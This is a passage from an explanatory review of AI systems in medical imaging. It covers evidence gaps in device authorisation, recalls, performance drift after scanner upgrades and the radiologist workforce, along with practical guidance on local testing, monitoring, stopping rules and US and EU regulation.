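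New equipment may require a new trial. The maker of IDx-DR adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one lower-contrast image per eye instead of two. It ran another prospective study of the adapted system at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. This is a sensible response to the problem Marcus describes, but few hospitals could run a new study each time they replace a scanner.

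MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older one. It did no better on interval cancers, giving 44.5% of them that score, compared with 45.0% before. Under MASAI's rules, more of the cancers would now get a second reader. The change looks like an improvement, but no trial has randomised 100,000 women to the new version, and another version would probably be released before such a trial finished.

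Even a very large trial contains few cases of any rare type. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers than those in the other group, 31 compared with 40, although they found more of almost everything else. These cancers can be subtle on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial had too few of these cancers to rule out a real weakness.

Radiologists may also change as they work with AI. In the first 80,033 women in MASAI, AI-supported reading found about 20% more cancers, and in the full trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to use the software, though chance could also explain the increase. Relying on AI might erode skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before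 their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and no one has shown the same effect in radiology. Most of the radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, so the trial can't show how well radiologists who have always worked with AI would catch its mistakes.

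## Imaging systems in everyday use

A trial usually follows one version of a system for a year or two. A hospital that buys the system may use it for much longer, through changes of scanner, software and staff, and often nobody measures how well it performs. Most of the evidence about installed systems comes from regulators' lists, recall notices and a few field studies.

### Authorised devices and actual use

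The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of medical devices that use AI had 1,614 entries in its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of these, 42 date from 2015 or earlier and 335 from 2025. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the list, including 135 of the 181 devices authorised in the first half of 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, attributes radiology's lead to how well deep learning suits diagnosis from images.

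The count is approximate because the FDA identifies devices mainly from the summaries of their authorisation documents, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also starts in 1995, long before modern deep learning, so some of the devices use older methods. It seems to include no general-purpose models that write free text, since the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

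It is harder to find out how many hospitals use these devices. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth says roughly half of US radiologists use AI, but he gives no source and works for a company that sells AI to radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department has more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that one of the clinic's own teams has released 17 algorithms into practice since 2019.

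Cost may hold other hospitals back. By mid-2024 the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, had set payments for only about ten AI devices, according to trade reporting quoted by IntuitionLabs. Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that a single product can cost a hospital tens of thousands of dollars a year and that most products look for only one condition. He describes a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one forearm bone and missed another an inch away. The company's representative explained that the system had not been trained on the second bone. More training could fix that fault, but a radiologist reading the same film looks at every bone and for every disease, so a hospital would need many such products to check for as much.

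### What manufacturers had to show

About 97% of the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The route does not require a prospective test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public documents for all 903 devices listed by August 2024. The documents reported a study of clinical performance for 505 devices (56%) and reported that there had been none for 218. For the other 180, they did not indicate whether there had been one.

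Even the reported studies were often hard to judge. Only 12 of the 505 were randomised trials and 41 were other prospective studies. Another 193 used existing records, and the documents for the remaining 259 did not give the design. Sensitivity was available for only 183 devices. A manufacturer may have sent the FDA more evidence than the public summary contains, but a hospital choosing between products usually can't see the additional evidence.

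For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature. Of the devices cleared by December 2025, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. A co-author told AuntMinnie that 0.3% of radiology tools had registered trials, which would be about three products (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

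These counts are probably too low. Windecker and colleagues had already found prospective studies for 53 devices on a shorter list, so either many studies were never registered or the search failed to match them to their products. It would also be hard to show that a tool for measuring kidney volume affects death or readmission. But even if the true number of trials were several times higher, most authorised devices would still lack one. The large breast-screening trials are therefore a poor guide to the evidence behind a typical product, and Marcus and Little's 2019 warning against treating early results as proof still applies.

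### Recalls

If weak evidence lets faulty devices onto the market, untested devices should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

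About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. This figure can overstate how early recalls tend to happen, because many of the devices were new and had not had time for a late recall. The researchers' survival estimates, which allow for this, still show the highest risk in the first year, when 3.4% of devices were recalled. Another 3.1% were recalled over the next two years combined.

A newer analysis weakens the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

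| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is large, but recalls also varied by device type. Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other characteristics, devices whose documents did not mention a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those whose documents did. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be substantial or zero.

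A scanner with an AI component can be recalled for an electrical fault, but the kind of failure that Marcus describes may never lead to a recall. If a network misses more tumours on one hospital's new scanner, the software is still working as designed, and the manufacturer may not hear about it. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that these systems are accurate in use.

### Systems in ordinary clinics

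*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) is one of the best-known field studies, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the company's retinal screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and the system checked the photographs for retinopathy. It rejected about a fifth of the first 1,800 or so photographs because they fell below a quality standard. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly. Patients whose photographs were unusable had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed the results for others.

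Refusing a poor photograph is a sensible response to an image outside the training space. IDx-DR also refused poor photographs and left few patients without a result, but its American clinics had eye drops and staff trained to retake photographs. The Thai study therefore shows that keeping a network's inputs close to its training data requires somebody to produce suitable images or look after the patients who are turned away. It provides little evidence about whether the network misread the photographs it accepted.

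Other systems have disappointed because of how people responded to them. In the 1990s, many American clinics adopted computer programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Wachter writes that their accuracy fell sharply outside the original studies, and he suggests that doctors who feared missing a cancer ordered biopsies for marks they would otherwise have dismissed. Those programs came before modern deep learning, but a modern network can become less useful even if its accuracy stays the same. More recently, *From model failure to system harm* reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that doctors respond less to colonoscopy software as its prompts accumulate.

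### Drift

Marcus's eighth criticism of deep learning in 2018 was that it presumes a largely stable world. He thought it would work best in settings like the board game Go, whose rules never change, and worse in politics or economics. His example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. Flu Trends was a fairly simple statistical model, so the example also shows that methods other than deep learning have this problem.

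Human anatomy hardly changes from one decade to the next, but the images a network works from do, because manufacturers keep changing how their machines produce them. Radiology is therefore less like Go, and more like economics, than it first appears. A mammography machine sharpens edges, reduces noise and adjusts contrast before anyone sees the picture. AI companies generally train on these processed images because clinics rarely keep the raw data, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026). The training images are also several years old by the time a product is ready. Ideally, developers count a mammogram as normal only after the woman's next screening has confirmed it, and by then the clinic may have upgraded its machine.

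Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. The systems included seven models of machine, and within each model they found two to seven versions of the control software and several styles of image processing. On the Siemens machines, the radiation dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. In one department with 14 years of records, the Hologic machines ran between two and six software versions at the same time. The researchers did not test whether these differences affected AI, but a developer would struggle to collect training images for every combination.

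Mackenzie and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many women after an image-processing upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. Resetting the threshold brought the recall rate back to normal. This may be the same UK episode that another review describes as a threefold rise. In the large NHS study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the software would have recalled 6.3% of women screened with an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened with a newer one. The two machines imaged different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap.

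The same researchers also saw a shift in live use. They had set the threshold with mammograms from 2016 and switched the system on in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, they saw that it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so it still ranked them well, but the threshold was wrong, as it had been in several of the external tests at new hospitals.

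Some changes do less damage. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer across an update to ultrasound software. Some generalised well and others poorly. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared one commercial AI system on three kinds of machine in a Swiss screening programme. Their main finding is in the title, but it rests on only 130 cancers across all three kinds.

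A change in patients' diseases can affect an imaging system as much as a change in equipment. Few cases have been measured in installed systems, but the best of the COVID-19 networks tested in Leeds did clearly worse when the X-rays included other kinds of pneumonia. A new respiratory infection could cause a similar change at a hospital even if its scanners stayed the same.

A widely quoted figure on drift comes from a study of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields, which found that performance declined over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of medical products that will deteriorate, and describes decline as a risk that may or may not occur. The direct evidence from imaging fits this more cautious view.

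### How long a change can go unnoticed

The NHS researchers noticed the problem within two weeks because they were looking for it and it produced hundreds of extra flags. A loss of sensitivity would have been much harder to detect. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the live run, and at that rate the 3,678 women in the first period would have had about 29. If the software had gone from missing three of those 29 cancers to missing six, the researchers could not have distinguished the change from chance. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists miss may take years to appear.

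The recall rate also varied a lot from week to week for reasons unrelated to the software, so a slow rise might go unnoticed even though a sudden doubling would stand out.

Most hospitals monitor their systems less closely than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring often depends on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm, so it can detect problems late. Cook and colleagues found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring. Researchers discovered several of the cases above only when they re-examined old images. Nobody knows how long a typical shift lasts before a hospital notices it, and some shifts have probably gone unnoticed and therefore unpublished.

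Marcus was right that a trained network depends on conditions staying much the same. The fourfold rise in recalls is a clear case of brittleness, since people could barely see the change that caused it. However, the best-measured cases were fairly easy to correct. The networks could still recognise cancer, and changing one number restored most of their usefulness. The NHS researchers found that the human readers' results had also shifted between 2016 and 2023.

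### Hinton's forecast and the number of radiologists

The best-known argument about AI in radiology is about jobs, and began in 2016 when Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists. In 2022, Marcus repeated his point that AI had not replaced any radiologists. Hinton has conceded that he was wrong about the timing, but still thinks he was right about the general direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

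His forecast may have discouraged medical graduates from entering radiology. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training places, which Wachter attributes to fear of AI. By 2024, the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

The United States now has a shortage of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400, even as the clinic installed hundreds of AI models.

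The forecast that AI will replace radiologists has also returned. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. In April, Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reported his claim that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed it, with major savings. He also said that AI was better than people at finding breast cancers. The NHS results give that second claim some support, since Google's system found more cancers than the first human reader at a slightly lower specificity. But mammography is one of the narrowest and most thoroughly studied tasks in radiology. The evidence is much weaker for abdominal CT scans, which could show any of hundreds of diseases.

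Seth replied that nobody has settled who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis if no radiologist had read the scan, since vendors disclaim responsibility. He also argued that the savings would be small, because radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. Both men have an interest in the outcome, Katz as an employer of radiologists and Seth as a radiologist whose company sells tools to them.

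Employment figures don't show whether the technology is good enough. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so even an error-free system could not take over that work under the present rules. Uncertainty about liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, among other duties.

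The number of radiologists a hospital needs also depends on demand for scans. If reading took up 60% of a radiologist's time and AI halved the reading time, each scan would need 70% as much of the radiologist's time as before, and the same staff could handle 43% more scans. If demand rose by 43%, the hospital would need as many radiologists as before, even though AI had taken over a large part of their work. American caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, considerably faster than the number of radiologists.

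That does not show that AI made them more productive, because they may have worked harder. A former emergency radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his colleagues are burning out as the number of scans grows. Wachter cites a survey of 6,726 radiologists in China in which burnout was 20% more common among those who used AI. However, burned-out radiologists may have been more likely to adopt it.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, and the shortage would be worse if hospitals had followed it. His prediction that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists has come partly true for a few narrow tasks, and the size of the workforce is almost no evidence about whether it holds for other tasks. Marcus's observation that no radiologist had lost a job to AI was likewise weak evidence that the networks were unreliable.

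Forecasts of the radiology workforce differ. Knowable Magazine reports a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by 26% or more over the next three decades. Wachter expects medicine to eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number to read far more scans, but he thinks this will take decades. Better evidence would come from places where the rules let software clear some scans without a doctor, because a hospital's decision to keep its radiologists would depend more on how well the software works.

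## What to require before and after installing a system

A manufacturer measures a system's accuracy on particular patients and scanners, and regulators authorise many products without a prospective trial. A hospital therefore has to test the system on its own scans and keep checking that it works.

| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Define the use, the patients and the findings covered | Doctors assume that the system checks for diseases it ignores |
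| Compare local patients and scanners with the training data | The network meets kinds of image it never learned from |
| Test on local cases without acting on the output | Performance that depended on another hospital's shortcuts harms patients |
| Check subgroups and scanners separately | A good average hides a group for whom the system does badly |
| Set the threshold on local scans | Shifted scores cause a flood of false alarms or missed cases |
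| Decide who reviews what, and in what order | Radiologists follow wrong advice, or nobody reads a scan |
| Monitor the system | An upgrade changes the results and nobody notices |
| Decide in advance when to stop | Staff who depend on the system explain away bad results |

### Describing the job

The definition should let a technician decide from the request form whether the system may read a scan. "Chest X-rays" is too broad. "Frontal chest X-rays of standing adults, to look for a collapsed lung" excludes children and patients too ill to leave their beds. It also makes clear that the system won't look for cancer.

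To compare its own patients with the training data, the hospital needs to know which scanners and software versions produced the training images, who the patients were, and how people or software assigned the labels. It should also ask how common the disease was at each training site, because large differences let a network score well by recognising which hospital an image came from. In the United States, the main public source of this information is the summary that accompanies a 510(k) clearance, according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026). The college also uses these summaries in AI Central, its online product catalogue. The summaries often omit important details, and if the manufacturer won't supply them, the hospital needs a larger local test.

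### Testing without acting on the output

In a silent test, the software analyses scans as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees the results. The hospital later compares these results with the best available diagnosis, such as one from a biopsy or a year of follow-up. It should also score the radiologists' original reports on the same scans, since a low score for both suggests difficult cases rather than a faulty network. The test also needs cases that a network relying on a shortcut would get wrong, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

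False alarms deserve particular attention when a disease is rare. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 1% of them have the disease, and the system's sensitivity is 90%.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy people flagged | 990 | 3,366 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8.3% | 2.6% |

The system finds as many diseased people as before, but the number of false alarms for each true one rises from 11 to about 37. A 24-point fall in specificity is the largest in the review by Suleman and colleagues, so it is not typical, and the figure is imprecise. According to the review, the fracture study behind it compared 50 patients with fractures to 50 without. If the external specificity of 70% came from 50 patients, the true value could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

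### How many cases a test needs

The number of diseased cases needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 diseased cases. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need about 13,900 unselected scans to find that many. At 100 scans a day, this would take more than four months.

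Estimating a specificity of 90% with the same precision takes 139 healthy patients, who would arrive in a day and a half. A silent test can therefore reveal a high rate of false alarms within days, but it needs months to show how often the system misses disease.

A hospital can shorten the wait by testing the system on 139 confirmed cases from its archive. But the archive contains only disease that somebody found, so the system may look better at finding disease than it is. Older images may also predate the current scanner software. And if disease is far more common in the test set than among ordinary patients, the share of alarms that are correct will be misleadingly high.

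The formula applies to each subgroup separately, so a hospital with three scanners would need 417 diseased cases in total to reach the same precision for each scanner. With 30 cases from a scanner, the margin is about 11 points either way. A sample that small can reveal a severe failure but not a moderate weakness. Hospitals with the same equipment could pool their cases, provided they still report the results for each scanner separately. It also helps to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because if there are enough of them, some will look bad by chance.

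### The threshold and the reviewers

The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of local scans and check it on another, because the threshold that works best on one set does so partly by chance. The threshold must also suit the staffing. If radiologists can review only 500 flagged scans for every 10,000 taken, a threshold that flags 1,080 is unworkable, however good its sensitivity. If raising the threshold enough to meet that limit would miss too much disease, the network doesn't rank local patients well enough, and the hospital should not install it.

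It is safest for radiologists to record an opinion before they see the software's output, since even experienced readers follow wrong suggestions. This takes more time than showing them the output first, so a hospital that wants to save labour has to give up some of the protection. It could keep independent reading for scans where a missed diagnosis would do the most harm. The hospital's plan should also name who reads the scans that the software can't process, and who takes over when it fails.

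### Systems that decline to answer

A system can abstain, which means sending a scan to a person instead of giving a result. In the simplest version, the software accepts only scans from scanner models and software versions that the hospital has tested. For a general-purpose model, an even more basic check is whether an image arrived at all, since leading models have described images that nobody sent.

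Other methods examine the image itself. Some measure focus and exposure, as the retinal system IDx-DR does. Some rely on the network's own confidence, or on whether several separately trained networks agree. Another group measures how far the image lies from the training images. The network turns the image into a list of internal features, z, and the software calculates

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

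where μ is the average list for the training images and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature that averaged 10 in training, with a standard deviation of 2, an image that scored 16 would have a distance D of 3. The system abstains when D exceeds a limit. This puts a number on Marcus's idea of a cloud of training examples, although a large distance does not prove that the answer is wrong.

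Detectors of this kind tend to catch gross mistakes, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest system, but do less well on subtle differences. A system's confidence is a weak guide at a new hospital, as Chapagai and colleagues' test in Hanoi showed. Abstention also does little about shortcuts. A system that has learned to recognize a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it can miss one without a drain, and it may not abstain, because the film can look ordinary in every other way.

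Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when unfamiliar scans are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of them but also stops 5% of the ordinary ones. It will send 575 scans to a radiologist, and only 80 of them, about one in seven, will be unfamiliar. This may be acceptable, because a radiologist can read the other 495.

The hospital should report how often the system gives no answer and for which patients. If the hospital counts only the scans that received an answer, a system could seem more accurate just by skipping difficult ones. The skipped scans might also come mostly from one group, such as patients X-rayed in bed.

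### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

A missed cancer may take years to appear, so the hospital has to monitor early, indirect signals as well as the direct ones that come later. The earliest come from the images. The hospital can log scanner software versions and track properties such as brightness, sharpness and the distance D. Many changes will be harmless, but one too slight for people to notice can still matter, as with the mammography upgrade that quadrupled recalls.

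The next signal is the number of scans the system flags. In the screening example, a clinic that reads 500 scans a week should see about 54 flags. Chance alone would keep nearly every week between 33 and 75. If specificity fell to 66%, the count would jump to about 173, and staff would notice within a week. A fall to 88% would raise it only to about 64, which is inside the normal range. To catch small, lasting changes like this, the clinic can keep a running total, known as a CUSUM chart:

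S = max(0, previous S + x − 54 − 5)

x is the week's count, 54 is the expected count and 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. In a normal week the total tends to fall back towards zero. With 64 flags a week, the total grows by about 5 each week, so an alarm set at 35 would sound after roughly seven weeks. Counts in real clinics vary more than chance predicts, so clinics should set these limits from the silent test.

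Flag counts are almost useless for detecting missed disease. If the system's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the weekly count would drop from 54 to between 52 and 53. The hospital can detect the change only from confirmed diagnoses, so it needs to link its scans to biopsy results, later scans and cancer registries.

Rereading unflagged scans at random is inefficient. In the screening example, the system leaves 8,920 scans unflagged, and 10 of those patients have the disease. A radiologist who reread 500 of the scans would find, on average, about half a case. Rereading scans just below the threshold, or those on which the radiologist and the software disagreed, should find more, though it will miss cases that the radiologist confidently ruled out and the software scored far below the threshold.

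Even confirmed diagnoses can give a misleading measure of a system's accuracy once doctors act on its output. Flagged patients get more tests, so doctors confirm more of the disease among them, while more disease in unflagged patients goes undetected. The measured sensitivity will then be too high. Giving a small random sample of unflagged patients the same follow-up reduces this bias, but it is expensive when the disease is rare.

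Upgrades are easier to check because the hospital usually knows when they happen. It can run a fixed set of confirmed cases through each new version of the AI software and compare the results. It can't use old images to test a new version of the scanner's software, but if the scanner lets staff save raw data, they could process the same examinations with both versions and see how many of the AI's answers change.

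### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule needs a threshold and a person with the authority to act on it. Suppose the hospital expects 90% sensitivity and decides to pause the system if it missed 7 or more of the last 30 confirmed cases. If sensitivity were still 90%, a batch of 30 cases would trigger the rule by chance about 3% of the time. The rule would be triggered about 84% of the time if sensitivity had fallen to 70%, but only about 39% of the time if it had fallen to 80%. A clinic that sees five patients with the disease a week would need six weeks to collect 30 cases, plus time to confirm them.

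Because this rule is slow, the hospital needs others that take effect sooner. For example, it could return the system to silent mode after any unannounced software change, or whenever the flag count stays outside its normal range for two weeks in a row. The plan should specify what evidence is needed before the system can resume. The hospital should also keep enough radiologists available to do the work without the system, since otherwise it will be hard to switch off.

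### Rules in the United States

American device law places most of its duties on manufacturers. Since 2 February 2026, they have had to follow a new FDA quality rule, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Most also need 510(k) clearance before selling an imaging product.

A manufacturer can list planned updates to its network in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its application. The plan lets it make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application. A network can therefore change, with the regulator's agreement, after a hospital has tested it, so the purchase contract should require notice of each update and time to rerun the fixed test cases.

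The FDA published its broader guidance on AI devices as a draft in January 2025 and has still not finished it. In the draft, the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor devices after sale for problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made the final version a priority for fiscal year 2027, along with a draft on generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) had issued a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

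### Rules in the European Union

In Europe, AI for medical imaging has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, and most products need an assessment by an independent body. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that needing this assessment automatically makes a product "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028.

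Once they apply, hospitals will have duties of their own as "deployers", which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. They must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk
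- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them.

These duties resemble several of the installation steps, but the article gives no sample sizes or accuracy limits, so the hospital still has to choose them. Hospitals already have one lighter duty under the AI Act, to help their staff understand the AI they use.

The high-risk rules have a large exception for older products. They will apply to a system first sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may cover many public hospitals. Elsewhere, a network that never changes could stay exempt indefinitely, even as the scanners around it change, so the exception includes some of the systems that most need monitoring for drift.

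The EU treats planned updates much as the United States does. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, an explanation of official EU guidance, says that a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Changes don't count as substantial if the manufacturer specified them clearly in the original documents and the assessors reviewed them.

Some of this may change before 2028. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The industry group MedTech Europe, which objected to having parallel duties under two laws, now sees the proposed revision as the best chance to settle its concerns.

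### What radiologists' organisations advise

The American College of Radiology runs ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises imaging practices that use AI safely, and Assess-AI, a registry that monitors how products perform in use. A registry can help when each hospital has too few cases, because a problem that causes two misses at each of 20 hospitals is much easier to see in the combined data. The college wants registries to report results by patient group and technical subgroup. It has also drafted a standard for using AI in radiology, which it planned to put to its council in spring 2026, and intends to base an accreditation programme on it.

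The college also says the main users should be able to interpret the images without the software. This requirement makes more sense for software that assists radiologists than for software designed to work alone, because it would rule out some of the most valuable uses, such as retinal screening in clinics with no eye specialist.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, by Angus, Khera and colleagues, reports that most standards for responsible AI cover safety monitoring or compliance, not whether patients do better. It adds that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. A hospital should therefore measure the result it bought the system for. In the English chest X-ray trial, alerts sped up reports but not cancer diagnoses, which a hospital would have missed if it had monitored only the software's accuracy.

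### Do these demands delay useful tools?

Testing costs money, and patients miss any benefit the system would have brought in the meantime. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists using AI found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Screening finds roughly six cancers per 1,000 women, so a silent test that needed 139 cancers would have to include about 23,000 women. If the system worked as well as it did in Germany, about 23 cancers would be found later or not at all because of the test, though some of them might never have caused harm.

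Harrison.ai made a version of this objection in a petition to the FDA in October 2025. It asked the agency to let manufacturers with an earlier clearance for radiology AI sell some new products without another 510(k) application. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that these manufacturers would instead have met requirements for studies after sale. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pointed out that this would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements.

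The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes its reasons. The agency reviewed the products it had cleared over several years in one category of image-analysis software. It had put each application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the applications came from companies with an earlier authorisation. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists can readily spot a system's errors. On a screening mammogram, they often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

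These are good reasons to keep the review, although some of the problems may have been minor. Review has not stopped new products, since the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through this route in 2025. That number doesn't show how long useful products had to wait.

Moving the checks from the regulator to hospitals would also have created a funding problem. The American College of Radiology notes that practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI and small ones may lack the resources to do it. The steps recommended here raise the same problem. Small hospitals will need shared registries or help from larger hospitals with the same scanners, and insurers or health services will have to pay for some of the work.

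A hospital can avoid most of the delay by testing in stages. It can make a first estimate of sensitivity from archived cases within days. It can also check whether the flag rate is reasonable by running the system for two weeks without showing radiologists the results. Radiologists can then start using the system while still reading every scan themselves, and the hospital can collect the remaining cases during that time. The evidence needed to begin should depend on the alternative. Where patients would otherwise have no examination, a clinic could reasonably start after testing the system on 35 diseased cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 10 percentage points, and narrow the margin later.
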